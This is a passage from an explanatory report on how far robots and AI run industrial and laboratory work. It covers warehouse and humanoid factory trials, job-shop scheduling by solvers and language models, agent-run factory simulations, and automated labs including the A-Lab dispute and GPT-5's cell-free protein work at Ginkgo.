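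Furniture assembly was the furthest from use. In the best demonstration, from the University of California, Berkeley, a robot held planks in place while a person did all the screwing. One plank had special handles so the robot could grip it. GPT-6 Astra scored 8% on RoboDojo's long-horizon tasks in September, which gives little reason to expect that robots will soon assemble a complete wardrobe.

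### Warehouse robots that already earn their keep

Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed robot arm that puts goods on fabric storage shelves and takes them off. It adjusts its grip to items as different as a book and a bag of sweets, and works at close to human speed. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that such warehouse systems are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%.

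Amazon said in May 2025 that its Vulcan robot could handle about three-quarters of the types of item in the company's warehouses. The robot works in an area closed to people and signals for a worker when it can't handle an item. A robot can therefore succeed more than 99% of the time and still leave people a good deal of work, because they have to handle the goods that don't suit it.

Stretch, a robot from Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers onto a conveyor, apparently faster than people do. It works in Gap's warehouses, among others. It runs by itself only while unloading, and an employee has to bring it to each container.

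Robots are more independent when they only have to move around than when they have to grasp objects. Amazon has over a million robotic units, most with limited autonomy, and one model, Proteus, carries loads of up to 400 kilograms across a warehouse floor. Rivière and Denain attribute the difference to tolerance for error, since a robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course without harm, but a gripper that far off will miss the object.

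Robots in commercial use mostly run purpose-built software for a simple job. Developers use large pretrained models, such as vision-language-action models, for harder jobs, where reliability is still too low for widespread use. The success of warehouse picking is therefore weak evidence about the general models that dominate robotics research.

Logistics companies are planning to try these more general robots too. GXO intends to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

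### Humanoids on the factory floor

Almost all the figures for factory humanoids come from the companies that make, test or buy the robots.

| Robot, site and date | Job | Work done | Success rate | Human interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW Spartanburg, 2025 | Load sheet metal parts for welding | 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | Not given by BMW | Not given by BMW |
| HMND 01 Alpha, Siemens Erlangen, January 2026 | Move containers from stacks to a conveyor | 60 an hour for over eight hours | Above 90% | Not given |
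| Apollo 2 with Gemini Robotics 2.5, two Mercedes-Benz plants, announced November 2026 | Pick loose brackets and sort them into trays | Not disclosed | 96% | Not given |

The Siemens trial gives enough detail to estimate failures per shift. Humanoid, a British start-up, tested its robot for two weeks at an electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. Despite the company's name, this model has wheels instead of legs. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) reports that it worked alongside people and other machines in live production. At 60 moves an hour, an eight-hour shift has 480 moves. A success rate of exactly 90% would mean

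480 × 0.1 = 48 failures,

or one every ten minutes. The companies reported a rate above 90%, so the true number should be lower. But if the 60 moves an hour include only successful ones, the robot could have made 533 attempts and failed 53 times.

How much work those failures made for people depends on how many the robot fixed itself. If a worker spent two minutes on each of the 48 failures, that would take 96 minutes, a fifth of the shift. If the robot recovered from nine in ten by trying again, a worker would have to help about five times. The published figures don't separate failures that workers fixed from those the robot fixed itself. To average less than one failure per shift, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.8%.

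BMW Group reports a much longer deployment in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure 02 helped build more than 30,000 cars over ten months. The robot handled 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, an average of one every 50 seconds. This is strong evidence that a humanoid can keep working in a real plant. The sample is also large enough to measure a failure rate well below 0.1%, so it is more frustrating that no success rate is given.

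BMW says the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, which over ten months would come to roughly 2,100 hours, more than the reported total. Either the daily shifts began partway through the trial or the robot stood idle for long periods. Figure's targets were to place more than 99% of parts correctly and to need no interventions in a shift, but they don't show whether the robot achieved this.

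BMW also picked a favourable place for the trial. The body shop was already highly automated, its staff knew how to introduce new machines, and transport robots delivered most of the material. There, movements trained in the laboratory carried over to regular shifts sooner than BMW had expected.

In June 2026 BMW gave the newer Figure 03 a more varied job at the same plant. Parts arrive mixed up in large containers. According to *BMW’nin yeni fabrika çalışanı Figure 03 robotu oldu* (Küstür, 2026), the robot takes them out one at a time and places them on a trolley in the order assembly workers will need them. A small train or a transport robot then takes the trolley to the line. The robot has to recognise each part, but the plant's production system has already set the order of the cars.

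BMW's pilot in Leipzig, Germany, uses AEON, a wheeled humanoid from Hexagon. BMW first assessed the robot on paper and in the laboratory, then tested it briefly in the plant in December 2025. It planned another test from April 2026 and a full pilot from the summer, covering high-voltage battery assembly and component manufacturing. AEON can carry different hands, grippers and scanners, so the pilot could show whether one robot can usefully do several jobs. Volvo has begun training AEON at its Belgian plant and wants to use it in production by mid-2027 (Guyot, 2026, *Après BMW et Mercedes, Volvo fait entrer des robots humanoïdes*).

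### The 96% result at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 robots took metal brackets from randomly filled bins and put them into trays in the order the approaching cars required, a task carmakers call *kitting*. The robots used both the Gemini planner and the motor policy.

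A 96% success rate with five-fingered hands is much better than many of the July results for such hands. It is still low for a car line, and Abel (2026), in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*, points out that a human worker does this job with practically no errors. The figure also depends on what counts as one success. If it applies to each bracket, a robot would fill a tray of ten without a mistake only about two times in three.

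*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that the companies did not disclose how long the test lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line was moving. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training had improved the model considerably, and that performance fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real lines. This is encouraging evidence that what the model learns in a practice area carries over to a factory. It does not show that the model could handle a new part, because the developers had prepared it for this one job.

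People were still faster than humanoid robots in car plants in August, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Mercedes-Benz could use a slower robot for kitting if the robot filled the trays well before the line needed them.

### Long runs outside car plants

Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that robots running its π0.6 model had made espresso drinks for 13 hours, folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These runs are much more informative than a short video clip. But the company chose and reported them itself, and they don't show how the robots would perform over months under a customer's control.

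DYNA Robotics reports that its DYNA-1 model folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention, at about 60% of human speed. About five napkins were badly folded, and none of them stopped the robot. The company also reports that in a later commercial deployment, its system folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business customers in three months, and that 99% of them passed the quality check.

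A rejected towel can go back to the start of the process, so a laundry can tolerate about 2,000 rejects in three months. The towels are also nearly identical, and Rivière and Denain don't treat the result as proof that a robot could fold a household's mixed clothing as reliably. For the pump shop, the nearest equivalent would be one robot loading the same type of casting for years, with a sensor that rejected any badly seated casting before the mill started.

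### Dark factories

A *dark factory*, or lights-out factory, has so few people on the floor that its owner could switch off the lights. Many machine shops work this way overnight. Before leaving the pump shop at 6 p.m., workers could clamp 30 castings onto pallets, enough to keep one mill running for 12 hours. A mechanical changer would feed the pallets into the mill. The control program would replace each drill after a fixed number of holes and measure each bore with a probe. If a drill broke, the program could switch to a spare or stop the mill until morning.

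All of this is scripted automation, which doesn't require machine learning. Because the mill follows a script, it stops when something happens that the engineers didn't plan for. If that happened with 1% of housings, about one night in four would end early.

Larger dark factories use the same method. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has used robots to build other robots since 2001, reportedly for up to 30 days without supervision. Philips makes electric razors in Drachten, the Netherlands, with 128 robot arms. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the plant still had several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as a sister factory in China. These plants need few people because they make huge numbers of similar products, enough to justify years of engineering. When the product changes, engineers have to design new fixtures and write new programs.

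Automated plants often use data to predict when a machine will fail. At BMW's Munich plant, the body-shop robots have over 600 welding tongs, which staff used to check by eye. According to BMW Group's *From press shop to validation*, maintenance workers fitted sensors that measure friction three times per shift, and software checks the readings for anything unusual. Replacing a worn set can still take hours because many of the robots are hard to reach. The software gives staff more time to plan a repair, which a person still has to carry out.

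Xiaomi says the software in the phone factory it opened in Beijing in 2024 can identify and solve production problems by itself. That would be much closer to planning and controlling production than a robot repeating a weld. Judging the claim would require knowing which problems the software solved and how many it left to technicians.

An empty building can also depend on people elsewhere. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots for eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but reported that many unusual situations needed a remote operator. Measuring how much a dark factory does on its own therefore requires counting the hours that all staff spend on changeovers, faults and maintenance, including staff who work remotely or visit during the day.

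### Is dexterity still a bottleneck in manufacturing?

Researchers and engineers disagree about how much factories would gain from robots with better hands. Rivière and Denain describe the view that manufacturers have already split their work into narrow tasks for machines and thinking tasks for people, which would leave few jobs for a more dexterous robot. The opposing view is that cheaper, more general robots would bring automation to small firms that can't justify a custom assembly line, and might also have uses that are hard to foresee.

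Manufacturers can often avoid a difficult movement by redesigning the product. In 2018 Elon Musk told investors about a Tesla robot that kept failing to pick up fibreglass mats for the top of a battery pack. Tesla tested cars without the mats, found no difference in noise and removed them. Similarly, a supplier could pack Mercedes-Benz's brackets in order instead of loose in a bin, although somebody would have to pay for the packing.

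The trials are evidence for the opposing view, that many manual jobs have still not been automated. BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo have automated their plants for decades, yet they are still looking for robots to do repetitive manual work. Handling connectors at CATL is another example, because an ordinary scripted arm has trouble with a cable that hangs differently every time. If few such jobs were left, these companies would have little reason to spend money on humanoids.

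Those robots also lack much of a worker's manual skill. In The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, said that true dexterity remains a distant goal and that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. His view of dexterity dates from Gemini Robotics 2 in July and may already be a little too pessimistic given the November results. Inefficient learning is probably more important for small manufacturers.

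If a worker needs two minutes to clamp each casting, loading the order for 200 pump housings takes six hours and 40 minutes. For most of its household challenges, Physical Intelligence collected up to nine hours of demonstrations per task, or hundreds of repetitions according to Scientific American. If clamping castings also needed nine hours of demonstrations, teaching the robot would take longer than loading the whole order by hand.

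For the pump shop, a robot that learned a new casting from five examples would therefore be worth more than one with better fingers.

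## Can AI run a whole cycle of production or laboratory work?

AI can run most of a production or laboratory cycle if people have prepared the site for one kind of work. People still choose the goal, supply the materials and repair the equipment. The most complete cycles so far have been in automated laboratories, not factories.

A full cycle has seven steps: choose what to make, plan the steps, schedule the machines, carry out the work, measure the result, diagnose what went wrong and revise the plan. In the pump shop, the cycle would start with deciding to take the order and end with finding out why a bore came out undersize and changing the next cut. Whether AI ran the whole cycle in each case depends on which of these steps it did and which people did.

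### The job-shop problem

Scheduling is the easiest of the seven steps to score. In a *job shop*, each job is a fixed sequence of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine for a known time. A machine handles one operation at a time and finishes it before starting another. The usual aim is to minimise the *makespan*, the time at which the last operation ends:

makespan = max (*s* + *p*),

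where *s* is an operation's start time, *p* is its duration, and the maximum is over all operations.

Suppose the pump shop has one mill, one lathe and three jobs.

| Job | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| Housings | Mill, 4 hours | Lathe, 2 hours |
| Valve bodies | Mill, 2 hours | Lathe, 5 hours |
| Shafts | Lathe, 3 hours | Mill, 3 hours |

If the housings arrived first, the shop might mill them first. The lathe would then finish the shafts at hour 3 and sit idle until the housings reached it at hour 4. Milling the valve bodies first avoids this gap.

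| Machine | Housings first | Valve bodies first |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | Housings 0–4, valve bodies 4–6, shafts 6–9 | Valve bodies 0–2, housings 2–6, shafts 6–9 |
| Lathe | Shafts 0–3, housings 4–6, valve bodies 6–11 | Shafts 0–3, valve bodies 3–8, housings 8–10 |
| Makespan | 11 hours | 10 hours |

The lathe has 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 hours of work, so no schedule can take less than 10 hours. The second schedule meets this *lower bound*, so it is optimal.

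A simple rule from the 1950s always finds the best order for jobs like these on two machines. Nobody has found such a rule for larger shops. If ten jobs each visit ten machines instead of one, the 3,628,800 sequences mentioned earlier become about 4 × 10⁶⁵ combinations, although many of them are impossible because jobs would be waiting for each other.

### Exact solvers and reinforcement learning

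An exact solver rules out whole groups of schedules that can't beat the best one found so far. Given enough time, it proves its answer is optimal. Many shops instead use a dispatching rule, such as "shortest operation first", which takes almost no computation. Reinforcement learning can train a policy to choose between these rules as the situation changes.

*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) compares these methods on standard problems. The percentages show how much longer each schedule was than the best one known.

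| Jobs × machines | CP-SAT, Google's free solver, up to one hour | Best of five simple rules | Neural network choosing rules | Learned short program choosing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 0.02% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% |
| 30 × 20 | 2.8% | 23.4% | 20.8% | 14.9% |
| 50 × 20 | 2.8% | 16.6% | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| 100 × 20 | 3.9% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% |

The solver did far better on all but the largest problems, where the learned program beat it. That program is a few lines of "if" and "else" that an engineer can read. One version checks conditions such as the share of machines that are free, then picks one of three rules. It trained 10,000 times on each problem it was scored on, which took about 22 minutes, so the result doesn't show that it would do well on new jobs without more training.

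Reinforcement learning also did well on large orders in *SLAB* (2026), a study of a factory that makes prefabricated building modules. On all 20 orders of 80 modules, the learned policy produced a shorter schedule than the solver CP-SAT found in ten minutes. Learning seems most useful when a problem is too big for a solver to find a good schedule in the time available.

### Language models as schedulers

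*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested whether 13 language models could write complete schedules from English descriptions, without tools. GPT-5.5 wrote a valid schedule for 98% of the 262 job-shop problems. The next best model managed 46%, and seven models, including GPT-5.4, produced no valid schedules. The models ran at their default settings, so some of the low scores may come from too little reasoning.

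A valid schedule can still be inefficient. For example, running one operation at a time breaks no rules but leaves nearly every machine idle. Across all problem types in the test, GPT-5.5's median valid schedule was 4.3% worse than the reference, but the average was 747% worse because a few schedules were far worse than the rest. The model also did much worse when jobs competed for several limited resources. It produced valid schedules for only 4% of the 200 hardest problems of one such type.

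When Sharma and Sharma reordered and rephrased 470 problems without changing their content, GPT-5.5's share of valid schedules fell from 84% to 61.5%. Like the results on the renamed planning puzzles, this suggests that even strong models get some help from familiar presentation.

A language model can also make scheduling decisions one at a time. *DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) tested this in simulated shops where jobs keep arriving and machines break down. On average, the ten language models tested finished between 1.0% and 1.9% later than the best schedule found for each problem. The best of 24 simple rules was 1.1% behind and the worst 51.5%. The models therefore avoided very poor schedules but had no clear advantage over a well-chosen rule, which runs almost instantly. In a separate comparison, a short statistical summary of the shop led to better schedules than a full description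 of its structure. Most of the ten models were small or cheap ones from 2025, so the strongest current models may do better.

### Language models that write scheduling programs

Language models have done best when they write a scheduling program instead of a schedule. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents based on Anthropic's Claude a problem with 100 jobs, 1,000 machines and 100,000 operations. The shortest known schedule took 533,080 time units, and a commercial solver had found it in three hours. No schedule can be shorter than 522,298 units, the length of the longest job.

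Sixteen sessions ran without human help, and 15 produced a valid schedule. The schedules' makespans (total completion times) ranged from 527,000 to 554,332, and five beat the old record. The best session took 102 minutes and cost about $10.

That session's first programs tried to shorten a schedule directly and made almost no progress. After 42 minutes the agent changed its approach. It fixed a target makespan *T* and looked for any schedule that met it. A job that needs *L* hours of work can then wait for at most *T* − *L* hours in total, so each of its operations must start within a window:

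*e* ≤ *s* ≤ *e* + (*T* − *L*),

where *e* is when the operation would start if the job never waited. In the pump shop, with *T* = 10, the housings need six hours of work and can wait for four. The lathe must therefore start on them between hour 4 and hour 8. The agent's program kept every operation inside its window and shifted operations until no two needed the same machine at once. Each time it succeeded, it lowered *T* and tried again.

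Albrecht and colleagues then ran the program, unchanged, on all ten problems in the same family. It beat the best known schedule for every one, and for two it reached the lower bound, which proves that those schedules are optimal. With 30 minutes and 16 processor cores, it produced schedules at most 1.6% above the lower bound. On the same computer, schedules from IBM's CP Optimizer were 2.6% to 5.3% above it, and those from Hexaly, another commercial solver, were 2.4% to 4.2% above. Both commercial solvers used default settings, and an expert might have got better results from them.

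No earlier schedule was this good, so the agent can't have remembered the answer. It may have remembered the method, because exact job-shop solvers have used time windows since the 1990s. But it still had to recognise that its first approach was failing and that time windows suited a problem whose machines are idle about 90% of the time.

Such specialised programs can do poorly on other problems. Another agent-written program, which scheduled machines together with two transport robots, beat the best valid published schedules on seven of ten problems where the robots were the bottleneck. On 21 problems where the machines were the bottleneck, an approach based on CP Optimizer did better than the program on 20 and equalled it on one. Agents' results also vary between attempts. On a further problem, only two of ten sessions beat the previous record, and three stopped after using less than a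 tenth of their time. Albrecht and colleagues warn that real factories are often less regular than benchmarks and have extra constraints.

### Factory test beds and unexpected faults

A schedule is of little use when the equipment behaves differently from the plan. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026), from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, tested how language-model agents deal with this. They simulated a small demonstration line with six stations around a conveyor, which makes a plate with five wooden blocks on it. The agents used Gemma 4 31B, an open model running on a single graphics card.

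The study compared three arrangements: a coordinator directing an agent at each station, station agents that message each other without a coordinator, and one agent in charge of everything. Each arrangement attempted nine challenges ten times each, making 270 runs in all. All three arrangements completed every run of the first five challenges, which included refilling an empty magazine and reworking a faulty product. In the sixth, which had two orders in progress at once, they succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs. The last three challenges contained faults that no machine reported.

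| Hidden fault | Coordinator | Station agents only | One agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assembly station has only defective blocks | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| First assembly station reports success but places no blocks | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Conveyor reports success but leaves the plate where it was | 100% | 50% | 40% |

Nobody had programmed a response to these faults. The single agent worked out from failed inspections that the first station might be at fault, and switched to the second. The coordinator usually kept sending plates back and forth between assembly and inspection until time ran out, using about two million tokens per run. It did much better with the broken conveyor, sending plates round the other way. This may be because routing plates was its main job. None of these arrangements reliably handled all three faults, as a factory would need.

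People had already done much of the planning. The single agent's prompt described the layout and the workflow step by step, and software hid any action that was physically impossible at that moment. The simulator also reported every change in the factory's state to the agents. A real factory would need reliable sensors to detect these changes. When the researchers withheld these reports from the single agent, it succeeded with the broken conveyor in only two runs out of ten, down from four.

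In another test bed, agents planned through a *digital twin*, a software model that stays linked to the equipment. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that the agents produced error-free plans that the modular production system could execute for 44 of 50 test tasks (88%). A person or an automated check would have to catch failures like the other six before the machines started.

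Köhle and colleagues suggest having agents write production programs instead of running the machines live. An agent would develop the program in simulation, and an engineer would approve it before it reached the real line. In the sorting-line demonstration described earlier, the agent installed its controller code itself, but the line had no moving parts.

Agents have also been used in machining. Köhle and colleagues cite a 2024 system in which GPT-4 assigned cutting operations to simulated CNC mills, and a later system on a physical shop floor, in which agents negotiated over which machine should take a job. A model that also designed the part would cover more of the cycle. GPT-6 Astra can already design in 3D, and a mill's cutting program is just text. The physical steps in between, such as choosing clamps that hold the part firmly without bending it, are harder for a model.

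### Early automated laboratories

Laboratories are easier to automate than factories in some ways, because robots can move many different experiments in identical containers. In December 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described an early system called Coscientist in *Nature*. It used GPT-4 to look up chemical reactions, read equipment manuals and write the code that ran the experiments. It carried out two well-known kinds of reaction that join carbon atoms, although people moved the sample plates between machines. When one of its programs used a command that the heating device didn't have, the system consulted the manual and corrected the code.

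The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic powders, automated more of the physical work. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, introduced it in November 2023. The lab had three robot arms and eight furnaces and cost $2 million, according to Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*.

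The A-Lab's cycle began with compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Software proposed a recipe for each, partly from published recipes for similar materials. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured the product by X-ray diffraction. Machine learning interpreted the pattern of scattered X-rays, which depends on how a crystal's atoms are arranged. If the product was wrong, the software tried another recipe. Chemistry World reports that the A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and that its developers said it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted.

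### The dispute over the A-Lab's materials

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised "very serious problems" with the analysis. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues then examined the results in detail and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

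One problem was disorder. Two metals predicted to occupy separate, regular positions in a crystal may instead share those positions at random in the real powder. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar diffraction patterns, and chemists often already knew the disordered one. Software that looks for the predicted compound can therefore report a success when the furnace has made a known material.

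Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, conceded that a person could analyse the diffraction data better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. The lab's developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, later rechecked the patterns by hand. Their *Author Correction* confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had mistakenly been included in the training data. They said "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

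The laboratory made 36 confirmed products from 58 targets, a success rate of 62%, down from the original 71%. This is still good evidence that it can find recipes and make powders, but not evidence of discovery. The errors were in measurement and diagnosis. Such errors are easy to overlook, and they are dangerous in a closed cycle because the software chooses its next recipe based on its analysis of the last product.

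### GPT-5 and protein synthesis

The largest of these experiments connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes an attempt to make proteins more cheaply without living cells. The process adds DNA to a *lysate*, the contents of broken-up bacteria, along with salts, sugars and other ingredients. The protein they used glows green, so the brightness of each mixture shows how much protein it has produced.

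One round went as follows:

1. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held 78 mixtures in four copies, plus reference samples.
2. A checking program rejected designs that broke the laboratory's rules.
3. Ginkgo's software turned the remaining designs into instructions for the machines.
4. Robots filled the plates, incubated them, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow.
5. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round.

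The laboratory tested about 29,500 different mixtures on 480 plates, in six rounds over six months. The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. It also yielded 3.04 grams per litre, compared with 2.39. The $698 comes from the earlier team's published figures, not from a new test of its recipe at Ginkgo.

Only part of the saving came from GPT-5's choices. Lysate and DNA made up over 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe, and Ginkgo's standard procedure set lower amounts of both. The new mixture costs about $1,283 per litre, compared with $1,676 for the earlier one. By the published figures, only about $64 of this $393 difference comes from cheaper ingredients of the kind GPT-5 could choose, and the rest comes from using less lysate and DNA. GPT-5 probably contributed mainly by helping to find mixtures that gave a high yield despite the smaller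 amounts.

Even the yield has several possible causes. Performance jumped in the fourth round, just after people had changed the DNA, improved the lysate, and given GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. But GPT-5 clearly came up with some ideas itself, because it had suggested several of the cheaper ingredients that were important in the earlier recipe before it saw that paper.

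Only two of the 480 plates had basic design errors. In one, GPT-5 exceeded the volume limit. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well. The low error rate is the result of both GPT-5 and the checking program, since the team had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as needed to allow for rejections. A second language model graded designs in the first three rounds but made no clear difference.

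The recipe may not work as well for other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, a standard test detected only six of them and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges this limit and says that people still had to improve protocols and handle the reagents.

The table shows who or what did each step in the three best-documented cases.

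| Step | Simulated Siemens line | A-Lab | GPT-5 and Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what to make | People | People, using computer predictions | People |
| Plan the steps | People wrote the workflow, agents applied it | AI | GPT-5 chose mixtures, people wrote the machine protocols |
| Schedule the machines | Agents | Laboratory software | Ginkgo's software |
| Carry out the work | Simulator | Robots | Robots, with people loading supplies |
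| Measure | Simulated inspection | X-ray machine | Light sensor |
| Diagnose | Agents | AI, later corrected by people | GPT-5 and people |
| Revise | Agents | AI | GPT-5, with process changes by people |

### From the laboratory to the machine shop

Ginkgo's robots handled standard plates and liquids of known concentration, and engineers had set up every instrument in advance. GPT-5 could specify any mixture within those limits, but not a new kind of experiment. Most of the enzymes it suggested went untested because no supplier sold them. The pump shop has less control over its materials. Its castings can arrive late or with hard spots, and a new customer may send a shape that fits none of its fixtures.

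Trial and error also takes much less material and time in a laboratory than in machining. A bad mixture wastes 20 microlitres of liquid, and hundreds of wells can be tested at the same time. Machining 29,500 pump housings at 24 minutes each would take one mill about 490 days. Some qualities of a housing, such as whether it leaks after a year of use, also take a long time to measure.

Quick measurements can be misleading even in a laboratory. The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in test tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid there. Another mixture yielded more than twice as much in the wells but cost slightly more per gram in the tubes. People had to run the tube tests by hand to find the cheapest mixture. A machine shop would face the same problem if it tested cutting speeds on small metal samples and then used them on full-sized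 castings.

The sites also depended on people for supplies and repairs, as Anthropic's AI-run shop did for restocking. In the first round, GPT-5 noted that identical mixtures were giving very different yields, with a variation of more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some so the machines could dispense them accurately, and changed others to stop solids from forming. After these changes, the typical variation fell to 17%.
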